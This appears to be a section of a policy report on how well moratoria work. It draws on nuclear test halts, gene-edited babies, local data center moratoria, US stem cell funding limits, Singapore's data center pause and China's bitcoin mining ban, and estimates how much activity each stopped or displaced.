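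The Soviet Union announced publicly that it would resume testing, and its first tests were easy to detect. Weak monitoring therefore does not explain why the halt collapsed, although diplomats had argued about monitoring for three years. No one could respond except by testing too. There was no signed text to settle whether French tests released Moscow from its promise, and no body to rule on the question.

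The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect them. It did not ban underground tests, which instruments alone could not reliably identify. The United States had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union had offered at most three, and they could not agree. Both countries tested underground for nearly three more decades.

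### Weapons research without explosions

The current American halt began in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium after a test that September. President Clinton extended it, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never come into force, but its monitoring network is largely in place. In October 2006 the network's seismic stations detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon from it. Instruments that good would have settled many of the arguments of 1959.

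By then much of the research had moved to places where such instruments are no use. American laboratories had carried out more than a thousand tests, and a designer unsure whether a change to a weapon would work could ultimately check by exploding one. In 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to find other ways to keep the existing weapons reliable. The resulting program, called stockpile stewardship, divides the problem into parts that scientists can study separately.

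In a nuclear bomb, conventional explosives first squeeze a shell of plutonium. In one kind of experiment, scientists replace the plutonium with another heavy metal, set off the explosives and take X-ray pictures of the implosion. In another they use real plutonium, but too little of it, or in the wrong shape, to sustain a chain reaction. The laboratories have carried out these "subcritical" experiments underground in Nevada since 1997. To study the later stages, when hydrogen fuses, they use lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California. In December 2022 its scientists got more energy out of a fusion reaction than the lasers had delivered to the target.

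Physicists write supercomputer programs that calculate how a whole weapon behaves. They run these programs on the designs of bombs that the country exploded before 1992 and compare the results with the measurements made at the time. If a program reproduces those measurements, they have some reason to trust it on a weapon whose parts have aged since. The laboratory directors report each year on whether the stockpile needs a nuclear test, and they have repeatedly said that it does not.

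The halt therefore stopped the explosions and displaced research to other methods within the same institutions. People disagree about how much it held back. Supporters of the test ban argue that no military would rely on a radically new, unexploded design for its deterrent, so the halt restrains new weapons even though research continues. Skeptics reply that confidence in old weapons must decline as the people who tested them retire. Both could be right. The United States also started with an unusual advantage, because it had far more data against which to check a program than a country that had run only a dozen tests.

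The change of method also weakened verification. From outside, a subcritical experiment looks the same as one that produces a very small nuclear yield. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of conducting experiments that produce such a yield, which Russia denies. Seismographs can't distinguish the two. Someone would have to measure radiation near the experiment, and neither country has agreed to that.

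### The edited babies

Editing an embryo releases no energy and needs no special building. A technician injects the editing molecules into a fertilized egg through a fine needle, with equipment that fertility clinics already use for other purposes. The pregnancy that follows is ordinary, and an edited child looks like any other.

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used this method to alter a gene called CCR5 in embryos from couples in which the man had HIV. Some people inherit a variant of the gene that protects them against most strains of the virus. Twin girls were born first, and a third edited child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy already under way.

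In 2003 the Chinese health ministry issued technical standards that barred fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. But these were administrative rules for clinics, and no criminal statute covered embryo editing. The international norm was vaguer. In December 2015 the first summit on human genome editing declared it irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions. He Jiankui presented his project as meeting such standards, and though nearly every specialist disagreed, no body existed to interpret the norm. Lander and others did not propose a formal moratorium until March 2019.

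He Jiankui got round the institutions that might have stopped him. He took unpaid leave from his university in early 2018. Officials in Guangdong province later found that he had raised the money himself, so no public funder could stop him by withholding a grant. They also found that he had forged an ethics approval. Chinese clinics could not offer fertility treatment to people with HIV, so his team had other men take the blood tests in place of the HIV-positive men.

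The Associated Press and *Science* later reported that several scientists had known something of He Jiankui's project to create gene-edited babies before it became public. Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser at Rice University in Texas, told the AP that he was present when some of the parents gave consent, although Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done any research on people. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing specialist at Stanford, heard of the plan early in 2018 and told He Jiankui that it was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, learned of the pregnancy in April. He wrote back that he disapproved and did not want to hear more about it, but remained an adviser for several months.

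Stephen Quake, another of He Jiankui's former supervisors, also knew of the pregnancy. Stanford investigated Quake and cleared him because he had urged He Jiankui to get proper ethical approval and had heard that he had it. That defence is reasonable, since the approval was forged and a colleague in California could not easily check a document from a hospital in Shenzhen. But several of these people disapproved strongly enough to tell He Jiankui so, and none of them is known to have told anyone who could have stopped him. Porteus and others have since said they weren't sure whom they should have told.

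He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted it to. He had hired a publicist, given interviews to the AP and recorded videos for YouTube, planning an announcement around the second genome editing summit in Hong Kong. On November 8, after the twins' birth, he entered the trial in China's public registry of clinical trials, which a scientist content to stay unknown would have had no reason to do. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the entry and published the story on November 25. The AP's account and the videos followed within hours.

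In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine without a license and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge shows how little law there was to apply. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has expressly forbidden implanting an edited embryo, and the most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison.

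Punishing He Jiankui could not undo the edits, and it is hard to establish what it deterred. The closest test is Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who announced in June 2019 that he intended to implant edited embryos too. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature that autumn, before the Shenzhen court had sentenced anyone, and he does not seem to have gone ahead. The credit therefore belongs to the ministry, which knew of the plan in advance because Rebrikov had talked about it. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory, and companies elsewhere now work openly on editing embryos.

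### What enforcers need

A permit office can most easily tell when the rule is broken, because builders must apply to it. It still needs a way to sort applications, which in Texas would have required a question on the form and a check on every automatic approval. It also needs someone above or outside it who can make it act. If a statute had set the pause and allowed residents to sue, a judge could have decided whether ERCOT had completed its review. Because the pause was set by a governor's letter, that decision was left to the governor.

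Funders can refuse money, but once they award a grant they depend on what grantees tell them, as the dispute over the Wuhan grant during the virus research pause showed. They also can't stop a scientist who finds money elsewhere. Measuring instruments can detect violations without relying on anyone's honesty, but only if the activity is large enough to measure, and there must be a rule for ambiguous readings. Monitoring also gives researchers a reason to do more of the work that instruments miss, which isn't always bad. For example, laser experiments and computer models are better than exploding bombs in the Pacific, even for someone who wants weapons research to stop.

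When there is nothing to measure, enforcement depends on the people close to the work. Scientists who knew about the embryos were bound by a professional norm against the experiment, but they had no duty to report it and no obvious office to report it to. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a mechanism for reporting illegal, unregistered or unsafe genome editing research. This would give scientists somewhere to report, but it would not protect a junior researcher whose career depends on the person being reported. A halt to AI research would have the same weakness wherever verifiers could find no physical trace of the forbidden work. The people best placed to see a breach would then be employees of the companies that stood to gain from it.

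## How much construction and how much research have moratoria stopped?

Even a correctly applied and well-enforced moratorium can stop very little if few people had planned to do what it forbids. For American data centers, the best estimate of the effect comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries. Its analyst Maya Barkin reviewed each project in places with local moratoria and judged which would open late as a result. In October 2026 she estimated that those places had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). She expected delays to about 2.3 gigawatts of it, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. *The Economist* cited the finding the same month.

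On these figures, the moratoria will delay about 11 percent of the capacity in the areas they cover. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, more than sixteen times the delayed amount. Developers may still finish all three projects, so the moratoria could cause no permanent reduction.

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the audit, from September, 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts faced delay. The estimate then grew by half within weeks, while the capacity in moratorium areas barely changed. The total includes so few projects that one more large campus can change it that much.

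The 2.3 gigawatts is also a forecast, and nobody will know for a year or two whether those projects open late. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check how it classified each project. The figure leaves out the pause on Texas permits, which was in force at the time, and can't include projects that developers never proposed because a county looked hostile. Both omissions make the effect look smaller than it is. Still, Miklian's comparison of counties also pointed to a small effect, though with a wide margin of error.

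### Missing the site, the permit or the timeline

The result is surprising because moratoria have become so common. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, and puts the total at more than 300. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a much higher total, and Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* gives only 183. These trackers count different things. KGTV's figure includes permanent bans, while Interconnected's covers only moratoria that are still active. Bommarito's open dataset, which also covers other industries, had 222 entries in April, 50 of them no longer in force.

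Many moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build a data center. In April 2026 the governor of Maine vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, in a state with less than 5 megawatts planned, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The article also mentions four Indiana counties with moratoria and no project past an early stage. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local fights over data centers, reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific project in view when it halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

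More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted moratoria since February, Carolina Journal reports. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, the free-market think tank that publishes the Journal, doubts that they will have much practical effect, because few places have the power lines, water and land that a large data center needs. A moratorium delays no construction in a town where no data center has been proposed, though the town can use the time to write zoning rules.

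The developer of a real project may already hold the approval that a moratorium withholds. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause that applies only to projects without building permits, according to S&P Global. In North Carolina, a developer can continue despite a moratorium if it has already secured zoning, submitted a complete application or started construction.

Other developers won't need the approval until after the moratorium expires. The North Carolina pauses last between several months and a year, whereas Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. During a one-year pause, a developer can work on design, grid studies and equipment orders, then apply for the permit once the pause ends. By November 2026, about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected in its top 20 states in 2027 was already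 under construction.

Only 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in moratorium areas, partly because of the choice of sites. The moratoria did not stop most of that capacity because, according to Barkin and colleagues, it either had legal protection or did not need the halted approval until after the pause.

### Why other counts are much larger

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that Relae, another tracker, found 16 projects stopped in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at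 $64 billion.

These totals and the SemiAnalysis audit can both be right, because opposition can delay a project through lawsuits, hearings and ordinary permits. One example is Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus for Oracle in New Mexico. The developers planned two gas power plants and requested a limit for each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter air rules apply. State regulators found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They ordered a hearing after receiving about 7,155 public comments.

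Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also need gas, and the State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. This delay should be counted as the result of opposition, not of a moratorium.

Data Center Watch's dollar total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, although the second included the 173 moratoria of June. This is only weak evidence that the dollar total and the number of moratoria can move separately, because a moratorium may take months to hurt a project. Still, it is a reason not to treat the dollar totals as a measure of what moratoria do.

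The counters also differ over which projects are real. By April 2026 large users, mostly data centers, had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, in a state whose record demand is about 85. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of those requests as "phantom" demand. They describe a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, whose developer promised to open the first 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images show no sign of construction. If a protest stops such a project, a tracker of announcements records a large loss, though probably nobody would have built it anyway. But some projects stopped early might have become real capacity by 2030, and SemiAnalysis would miss those losses because it leaves low-probability projects out of its timelines.

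Even real projects often run late without any opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a February 2026 estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centers due worldwide that year could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this estimate is far too high, but they describe a New Jersey campus whose developer had promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and had about 25 running in mid-December. Suppliers had delivered late, and the cooling equipment took months to install. If a council had passed a moratorium that autumn, people could easily have blamed it for the delay.

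Dollars are also hard to convert into computing capacity. An announced price may cover only the buildings and power equipment, or it may include the chips, which cost much more. Suppose a gigawatt costs roughly $12 billion without chips and $47 billion with them. Data Center Watch's $130 billion would then represent about 11 gigawatts if the prices exclude chips, or less than three if they include them. A single project can also dominate such a total. Project Jupiter's announced price alone exceeds everything the group counted in that quarter.

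Both SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch have commercial incentives that could bias their counts. SemiAnalysis markets its *Datacenter Industry Model* to investors, chip vendors and the companies that run the largest data centers. Large delays would also embarrass it, because it has publicly forecast 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027, a forecast that *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) itself calls aggressive. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). The group sells some of its reports, and people have more reason to buy reports about political risk when the risk looks large. These incentives don't make either figure wrong, and SemiAnalysis's customers would notice if the buildings it forecast failed to appear. SemiAnalysis's audit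 is the better guide to the effect of moratoria, because SemiAnalysis at least tried to link each delay to a rule.

### The limits on stem cell funding

The best-measured case in research is the American limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, in force from 2001 to 2009. President George W. Bush never presented it as temporary, so it was not strictly a moratorium, but it withheld money from a type of research, as the 2014 virus pause later did. It also lasted long enough for economists to study the results.

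Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first grew human ones in 1998, with private money, because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory as a "line", which other scientists can study without destroying more embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on lines that already existed that day and refused it for any created later. His administration said that more than 60 lines qualified, but only 21 became available to researchers. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

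Federal agencies had never funded work on human embryonic stem cells before Bush's policy. The Clinton administration had drafted more permissive rules in 2000, but Bush took office before anyone received a grant under them. Under Bush's policy, spending by the National Institutes of Health on these cells rose from about $10 million in 2002 to about $88 million in 2008. Since American research was growing throughout, any research the policy stopped would be the additional work scientists would have done under looser rules.

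The policy let researchers work on newer lines with other money. But a laboratory that also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work separate, including the microscopes and the electricity bill, so some universities built separate laboratories. A rich university could afford this more easily than a small one.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They measured follow-on research by counting the later papers that cited important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. To estimate what Americans would have published without the policy, they used two comparisons. The first was with scientists in other countries, who worked on the same cells but did not depend on American federal grants. The second was with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. This was another young field that drew wide attention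 from 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time instead of levels. Suppose, with invented figures, that follow-on papers on stem cells tripled abroad after 2001 but only doubled in the United States, while papers on RNA interference grew equally fast in both. If American stem cell papers had kept pace, they would also have tripled, so doubling left them a third below the expected number.

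Furman, Murray and Stern found that American research on human embryonic stem cells ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the United States limited federal funding for it in 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery, which left the field more concentrated and more international than before.

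The design is much better than a simple count of papers before and after 2001, but it has limits. The field was only three years old when the policy began, so there were few earlier papers from which to estimate the normal trend. Using RNA interference as the comparison could also exaggerate the loss. In May 2001 a group in Germany showed that the method worked in mammalian cells, which made it far more useful. If American laboratories took it up faster than foreign ones, the expected level for American stem cell research would be too high. Foreign governments might also have seen an opening and increased their stem cell funding, which would widen the gap without any further fall in American work.

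A simpler count gave a similar result. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2006 that the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells had fallen from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. But one would expect that share to fall as more countries entered a new field, even without a funding limit.

### A study that found no overall effect

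Keyvan Vakili and colleagues disagreed in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States between 2001 and 2010* (2015). They compared publications on embryonic stem cells with those in other areas of stem cell and genetic research, and found no significant effect on the American total, which kept pace after a brief lag in the early 2000s.

Both studies found a dip in the first years and then a recovery, so they agree more than their headline results suggest. A temporary dip matters less in a total for the whole decade. The studies still disagree about how deep the dip was, and the answer depends on which field's growth one thinks is the right comparison for embryonic stem cell research. The early delay seems well supported, but there is much less support for the claim that the policy held back American research for all eight years.

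State governments supplied some of the missing money. In November 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, and New Jersey, Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland and New York also set up programs. Karmali, Jones and Levine counted about $1.25 billion in grants from these six states by the end of 2009, in *Tracking and assessing the rise of state-funded stem cell research* (2010). Much of it went to work that federal agencies could have funded. State money also can't explain the start of the recovery, because lawsuits kept California from selling its bonds until 2007. Private money came sooner, and in March 2004 Douglas Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 new lines made without federal funds and offered them to other scientists.

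Vakili and colleagues also found more collaboration between American scientists and those in countries with flexible rules, including Britain, Israel, Canada and China. A joint paper counts as American output even if the foreign laboratory did the part that American grants could not pay for, so the recovery in papers could overstate how much work returned to American laboratories.

Other scientists looked for cells that did not require embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones by switching on four genes, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's both did it with human cells. Supporters of Bush's policy took this as proof that the limit had pushed science toward a better method. Thomson and Alan Leshner rejected that account in the *Washington Post*, saying that the work depended on earlier research with embryonic cells. Yamanaka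 worked in Japan, where the American policy did not apply, so it deserves little direct credit for his discovery. The new cells also did not quickly replace embryonic ones. *Democracy Derived?* (2011), a review of the literature by Christopher Scott and colleagues, found that scientists increasingly used both kinds together, often with embryonic cells as the standard of comparison.

### Comparing the two results

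| | Local data center moratoria | Stem cell funding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Scattered towns, cities and counties | Federal research funding nationwide |
| What governments withheld | Approvals for new projects | Grants for work on newer cell lines |
| What the analysts measured | Capacity likely to open late | Papers that cite the field's early work |
| Main estimate | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | US research 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly in 2001–2003 |
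| Basis of the estimate | Judgment of each project's permits and schedule | Comparison with foreign scientists and another field |

The difference between 11 percent and 35 to 40 percent does not show that research moratoria stop more, because a county can affect only the projects within its borders, whereas Bush's policy applied to every American laboratory that wanted federal money for this work. It would be fairer to compare the policy with a national halt to data center permits, or a county moratorium with a ban at one university, but neither comparison exists.

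The permit rule, however, has more legal force than the funding limit. A developer without a required permit cannot lawfully build on that site, however much money it has, whereas a biologist without a federal grant could turn to a state or a donor. The funding limit seems to have had a large early effect despite this weakness, perhaps because alternative funders took time to organize. The effect might have been larger if the limit had also covered the older lines.

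The units also differ, because the output of data centers is fairly interchangeable and papers are much less alike. A gigawatt of data centers that opens a year late loses a year of that output. A field could lose a third of its papers and still make its most important discovery on time, or lose only a few and miss it. The stem cell estimate also compares American research with research abroad. If foreign laboratories took up work that American ones dropped, that work would count once as an American loss and again as a foreign gain, and the estimate would overstate how much research the world lost.

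State governments are now moving toward halts closer in scale to the stem cell policy. Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers in October 2026 and plans to continue until July 2027. According to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, nine states had a governor or governor-elect after the November elections who had imposed or promised a pause. Thomas works for Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, and his 41 percent includes plans that may never become buildings. But Barkin and colleagues, who use a stricter standard for which projects are real, still expect 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. Those projects need more approvals than the ones due in 2027, and a statewide pause leaves developers fewer nearby places to build.

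## Where does the stopped activity go?

Developers who face a pause in one state can look for sites in another, and critics of moratoria often assume that they will. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) writes that a prohibited data center "simply goes elsewhere", though he offers no measurement. If he were right, the displaced share would be 100 percent, and a local moratorium could never reduce total construction.

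Halted activity can move to another place, funder or method, or continue in secret. American stem cell research moved partly to foreign laboratories and partly to funding from state governments. Nuclear weapon designers turned to computer simulation. He Jiankui worked in secret. In each case, the analyst has to separate activity that moved because of the halt from activity that would have grown elsewhere anyway.

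### Singapore and Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centers, which were straining its supply of land and power, without passing a law. According to an article carried by the business news site BeBeez, companies learned of the halt when they could not get permits, and government agencies acknowledged it only in late 2020. The trade minister announced the end of the review behind the halt in January 2022. Gan (2022), in *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, counted more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 megawatts of capacity, and said the government would be more selective about new ones.

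Singapore reopened approvals that year but rationed them. It awarded about 80 megawatts through a competition in 2023, and in May 2024 it announced plans to add at least 300 more, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. A provisional award of 200 megawatts in 2026 was far less than applicants wanted. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

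Johor had 10 megawatts of data centers in operation in 2021 and more than 900 at the end of 2025, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte cited in Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. The rating agency Moody's gives a similar total of 897 megawatts, reported in Malay Mail's *Moody’s notes Johor integrates into Singapore strategies*. Larger totals usually include planned capacity. For example, DC Byte (2024) counted early-stage projects when it put Johor above 1,500 megawatts.

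At Singapore's earlier rate of growth, the pause could explain only about half of Johor's increase of about 890 megawatts, even if it had stopped all of that growth and every megawatt had gone to Johor. Singapore had been adding about 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*, which comes to 450 megawatts over three years.

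At first the pause stopped even less than that, because developers could finish projects the government had already approved. The property firm JLL lists several data centers that opened in Singapore in 2021, another from Google in 2022 and one from Meta due in 2023. By May 2024 the government put national capacity at more than 1,400 megawatts. If the government was counting the same way as in 2021, capacity had kept growing at close to its old pace.

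The pause may also have had a larger effect. Demand was rising, so developers would probably have wanted more than 150 megawatts a year, and Singapore continued to turn them away through rationing after 2022. Six years of lost growth at the old rate would be 900 megawatts, about as much as Johor gained, before subtracting what Singapore built. The answer depends a good deal on whether the rationing counts as part of the pause.

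Singapore's pause gave developers a reason to look at both Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, where the data centre industry grew much less, but it can't explain why they preferred Johor. One operator bought land in both places during the pause and built in Johor first because approvals came faster there, Kontinentalist reports. Malaysia also offered generous tax exemptions, and its state-owned power company opened a faster route to a grid connection in 2023.

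Writers at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute, differ on how much the pause contributed to Johor's boom. Fulcrum's *Data Centres* calls it the catalyst, while Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability* lists it as one of three drivers, with growing demand for computing and Johor's supply of power, water, land and cables. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, follows events from 2017 to 2026 and emphasizes how AI-driven events abroad interacted with domestic ones. Much of Johor's early capacity had only a few customers. The Edge Singapore reports that developers built about 200 megawatts mostly for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Sea Group, a Singaporean internet company. Sea might well have chosen Singapore if it could. It is harder to judge whether ByteDance would have, because Chinese firms had their own reasons to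 want servers in a neutral country.

The pause very likely brought developers to Johor sooner, judging by the timing and the operator's land purchases. But most of the capacity opened after 2022, during the AI boom, and nobody seems to have used a proper comparison group to estimate how much of it was due to the pause.

Singapore wanted to protect its own grid and land, so it still largely achieved its aim when data centers went to Malaysia. The climate benefited less, because Malaysia burns far more coal for electricity than Singapore does. Malaysia has since become selective too. In February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the country had restricted new data centers unrelated to AI for nearly two years, according to *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center* in the newsletter jssezmonitor. Anyone hoping to slow AI would have wanted Malaysia to restrict AI data centers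 instead.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining was a ban rather than a moratorium because it had no planned end. But it provides the best measurements of what happens when a large country suddenly halts an industry whose main inputs are computers and electricity. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and about every ten minutes one miner wins new bitcoins. Analysts measure the industry's size by its total guesses per second, in exahashes (a billion billion guesses each).

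On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council announced the crackdown. Over the next four weeks the main mining provinces issued their own orders, and Sichuan told its electricity companies to cut miners off. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that in June the worldwide network lost 38 percent of its computing power, roughly China's share at the time. Rauchs's team at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked miners' locations using data from mining pools, the groups through which miners share their winnings.

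| Share of world bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns use Cambridge data. The Cambridge center has not updated its map since January 2022 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, 2025), so the last column uses estimates by the mining services company Luxor, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The two sources use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

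China's return to 21 percent is the most striking entry. Its reported share went from zero in August 2021 to 22.3 percent (30 exahashes per second) in September. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) says nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It says many miners in China probably hid their location after the ban by routing their connections through servers in other countries, then reappeared in the data when they grew more confident and switched to Chinese servers.

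The 38 percent fall in June was real, because a miner can't fake the network's total. Many machines must have been switched off, and some of them probably started again in China over the summer while appearing to be abroad. If so, the August figures exaggerate how much mining had left China. Those figures place 9 percent of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland together, where there was little or no sign of actual mines.

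Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimated the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1 percent late in 2025. Sales of mining machines support the estimate. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*, although some buyers may have shipped their machines abroad. Miners have returned largely because Xinjiang generates cheap electricity that it can't send to other provinces.

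Chinese officials still raid Bitcoin mines, but the effect of the raids is easy to overstate. In December 2025 a former Canaan executive said that a crackdown in Xinjiang had removed about 100 exahashes from the network. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss closer to 20 exahashes.

China's share of the network is smaller than before the ban, but its miners now do more computing than they did then, if the available estimates are even approximately right. The network had nearly regained its pre-ban size in December 2021, at 194 exahashes, so China's 46 percent share before the ban was roughly 90 exahashes. Luxor's estimate for China in mid-2026 is 115. Miners there may still use less electricity than before the ban, because newer machines are much more efficient.

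### How much mining the ban moved

Some of the growth in American bitcoin mining after China's ban would surely have happened without it, so the network's recovery by December 2021 is weaker evidence of complete displacement than it looks. The industry was already growing, and China's share was already falling. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the ban, while the American share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent.

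George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, used electricity data to separate the ban's effect from these trends. They compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces, before and after May 2021, and did the same for five American mining states and the rest of the country. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state. The displaced share is the total American rise divided by the total Chinese fall:

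(5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) = 2,095 ÷ 6,768 ≈ 31 percent

The same calculation for electricity from fossil fuels gives 37 percent. Trade records support this picture, since American imports of mining machines grew 58 percent more than imports of similar electronics after the ban. Old coal plants in the mining states also ran longer hours, while those elsewhere were winding down.

This is evidence of cause, but the 31 percent estimate is not very secure. When George and colleagues analyzed China alone, they estimated a smaller fall of 1,170 gigawatt-hours per province, of which the American increase would offset about 45 percent. Both percentages cover only displacement to the United States. The researchers found no clear rise in electricity use in other mining countries, although Kazakhstan's share of mining more than doubled between April and August. Electricity is also only a proxy for computing,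 since a miner who replaced old machines in Sichuan with new ones in Texas could do the same work on less power.

The ban did more than move Chinese machines abroad. When those machines shut down, the bitcoin software made the puzzle easier, through an adjustment it makes every two weeks or so to keep the pace steady. Each remaining machine then earned more, which gave American miners a reason to expand. George and colleagues think new demand from American miners explains the imports better than Chinese miners selling idle equipment does. Much of the activity therefore shifted to other companies, and would have done so even if no Chinese miner had moved.

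Hardware can also change use without moving, as happened when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched in September 2022 to a system that needs no mining. Its miners had used graphics processors, general-purpose chips that also run AI, whereas bitcoin machines can do little except mine. Within days, the computing power used to mine other coins on the same kinds of chips rose by an amount equal to about 30 percent of what Ethereum had used. George and colleagues call this a rough figure because the coins use different puzzles.

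### Companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association, issued a non-binding call for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Lander and others had proposed a moratorium in 2019 with an initial period of five years. The three groups' members mostly develop treatments that edit the cells of patients already born, and they had good reason to fear that another scandal over edited babies would hurt that work too.

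Companies were raising money for the opposite purpose. That summer the entrepreneur Cathy Tie was promoting a company, first called the Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics, that would correct inherited diseases in embryos. In October another American company, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It also reported that Preventive had looked into places where it might lawfully implant an edited embryo, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was still doing laboratory research and would not rush.

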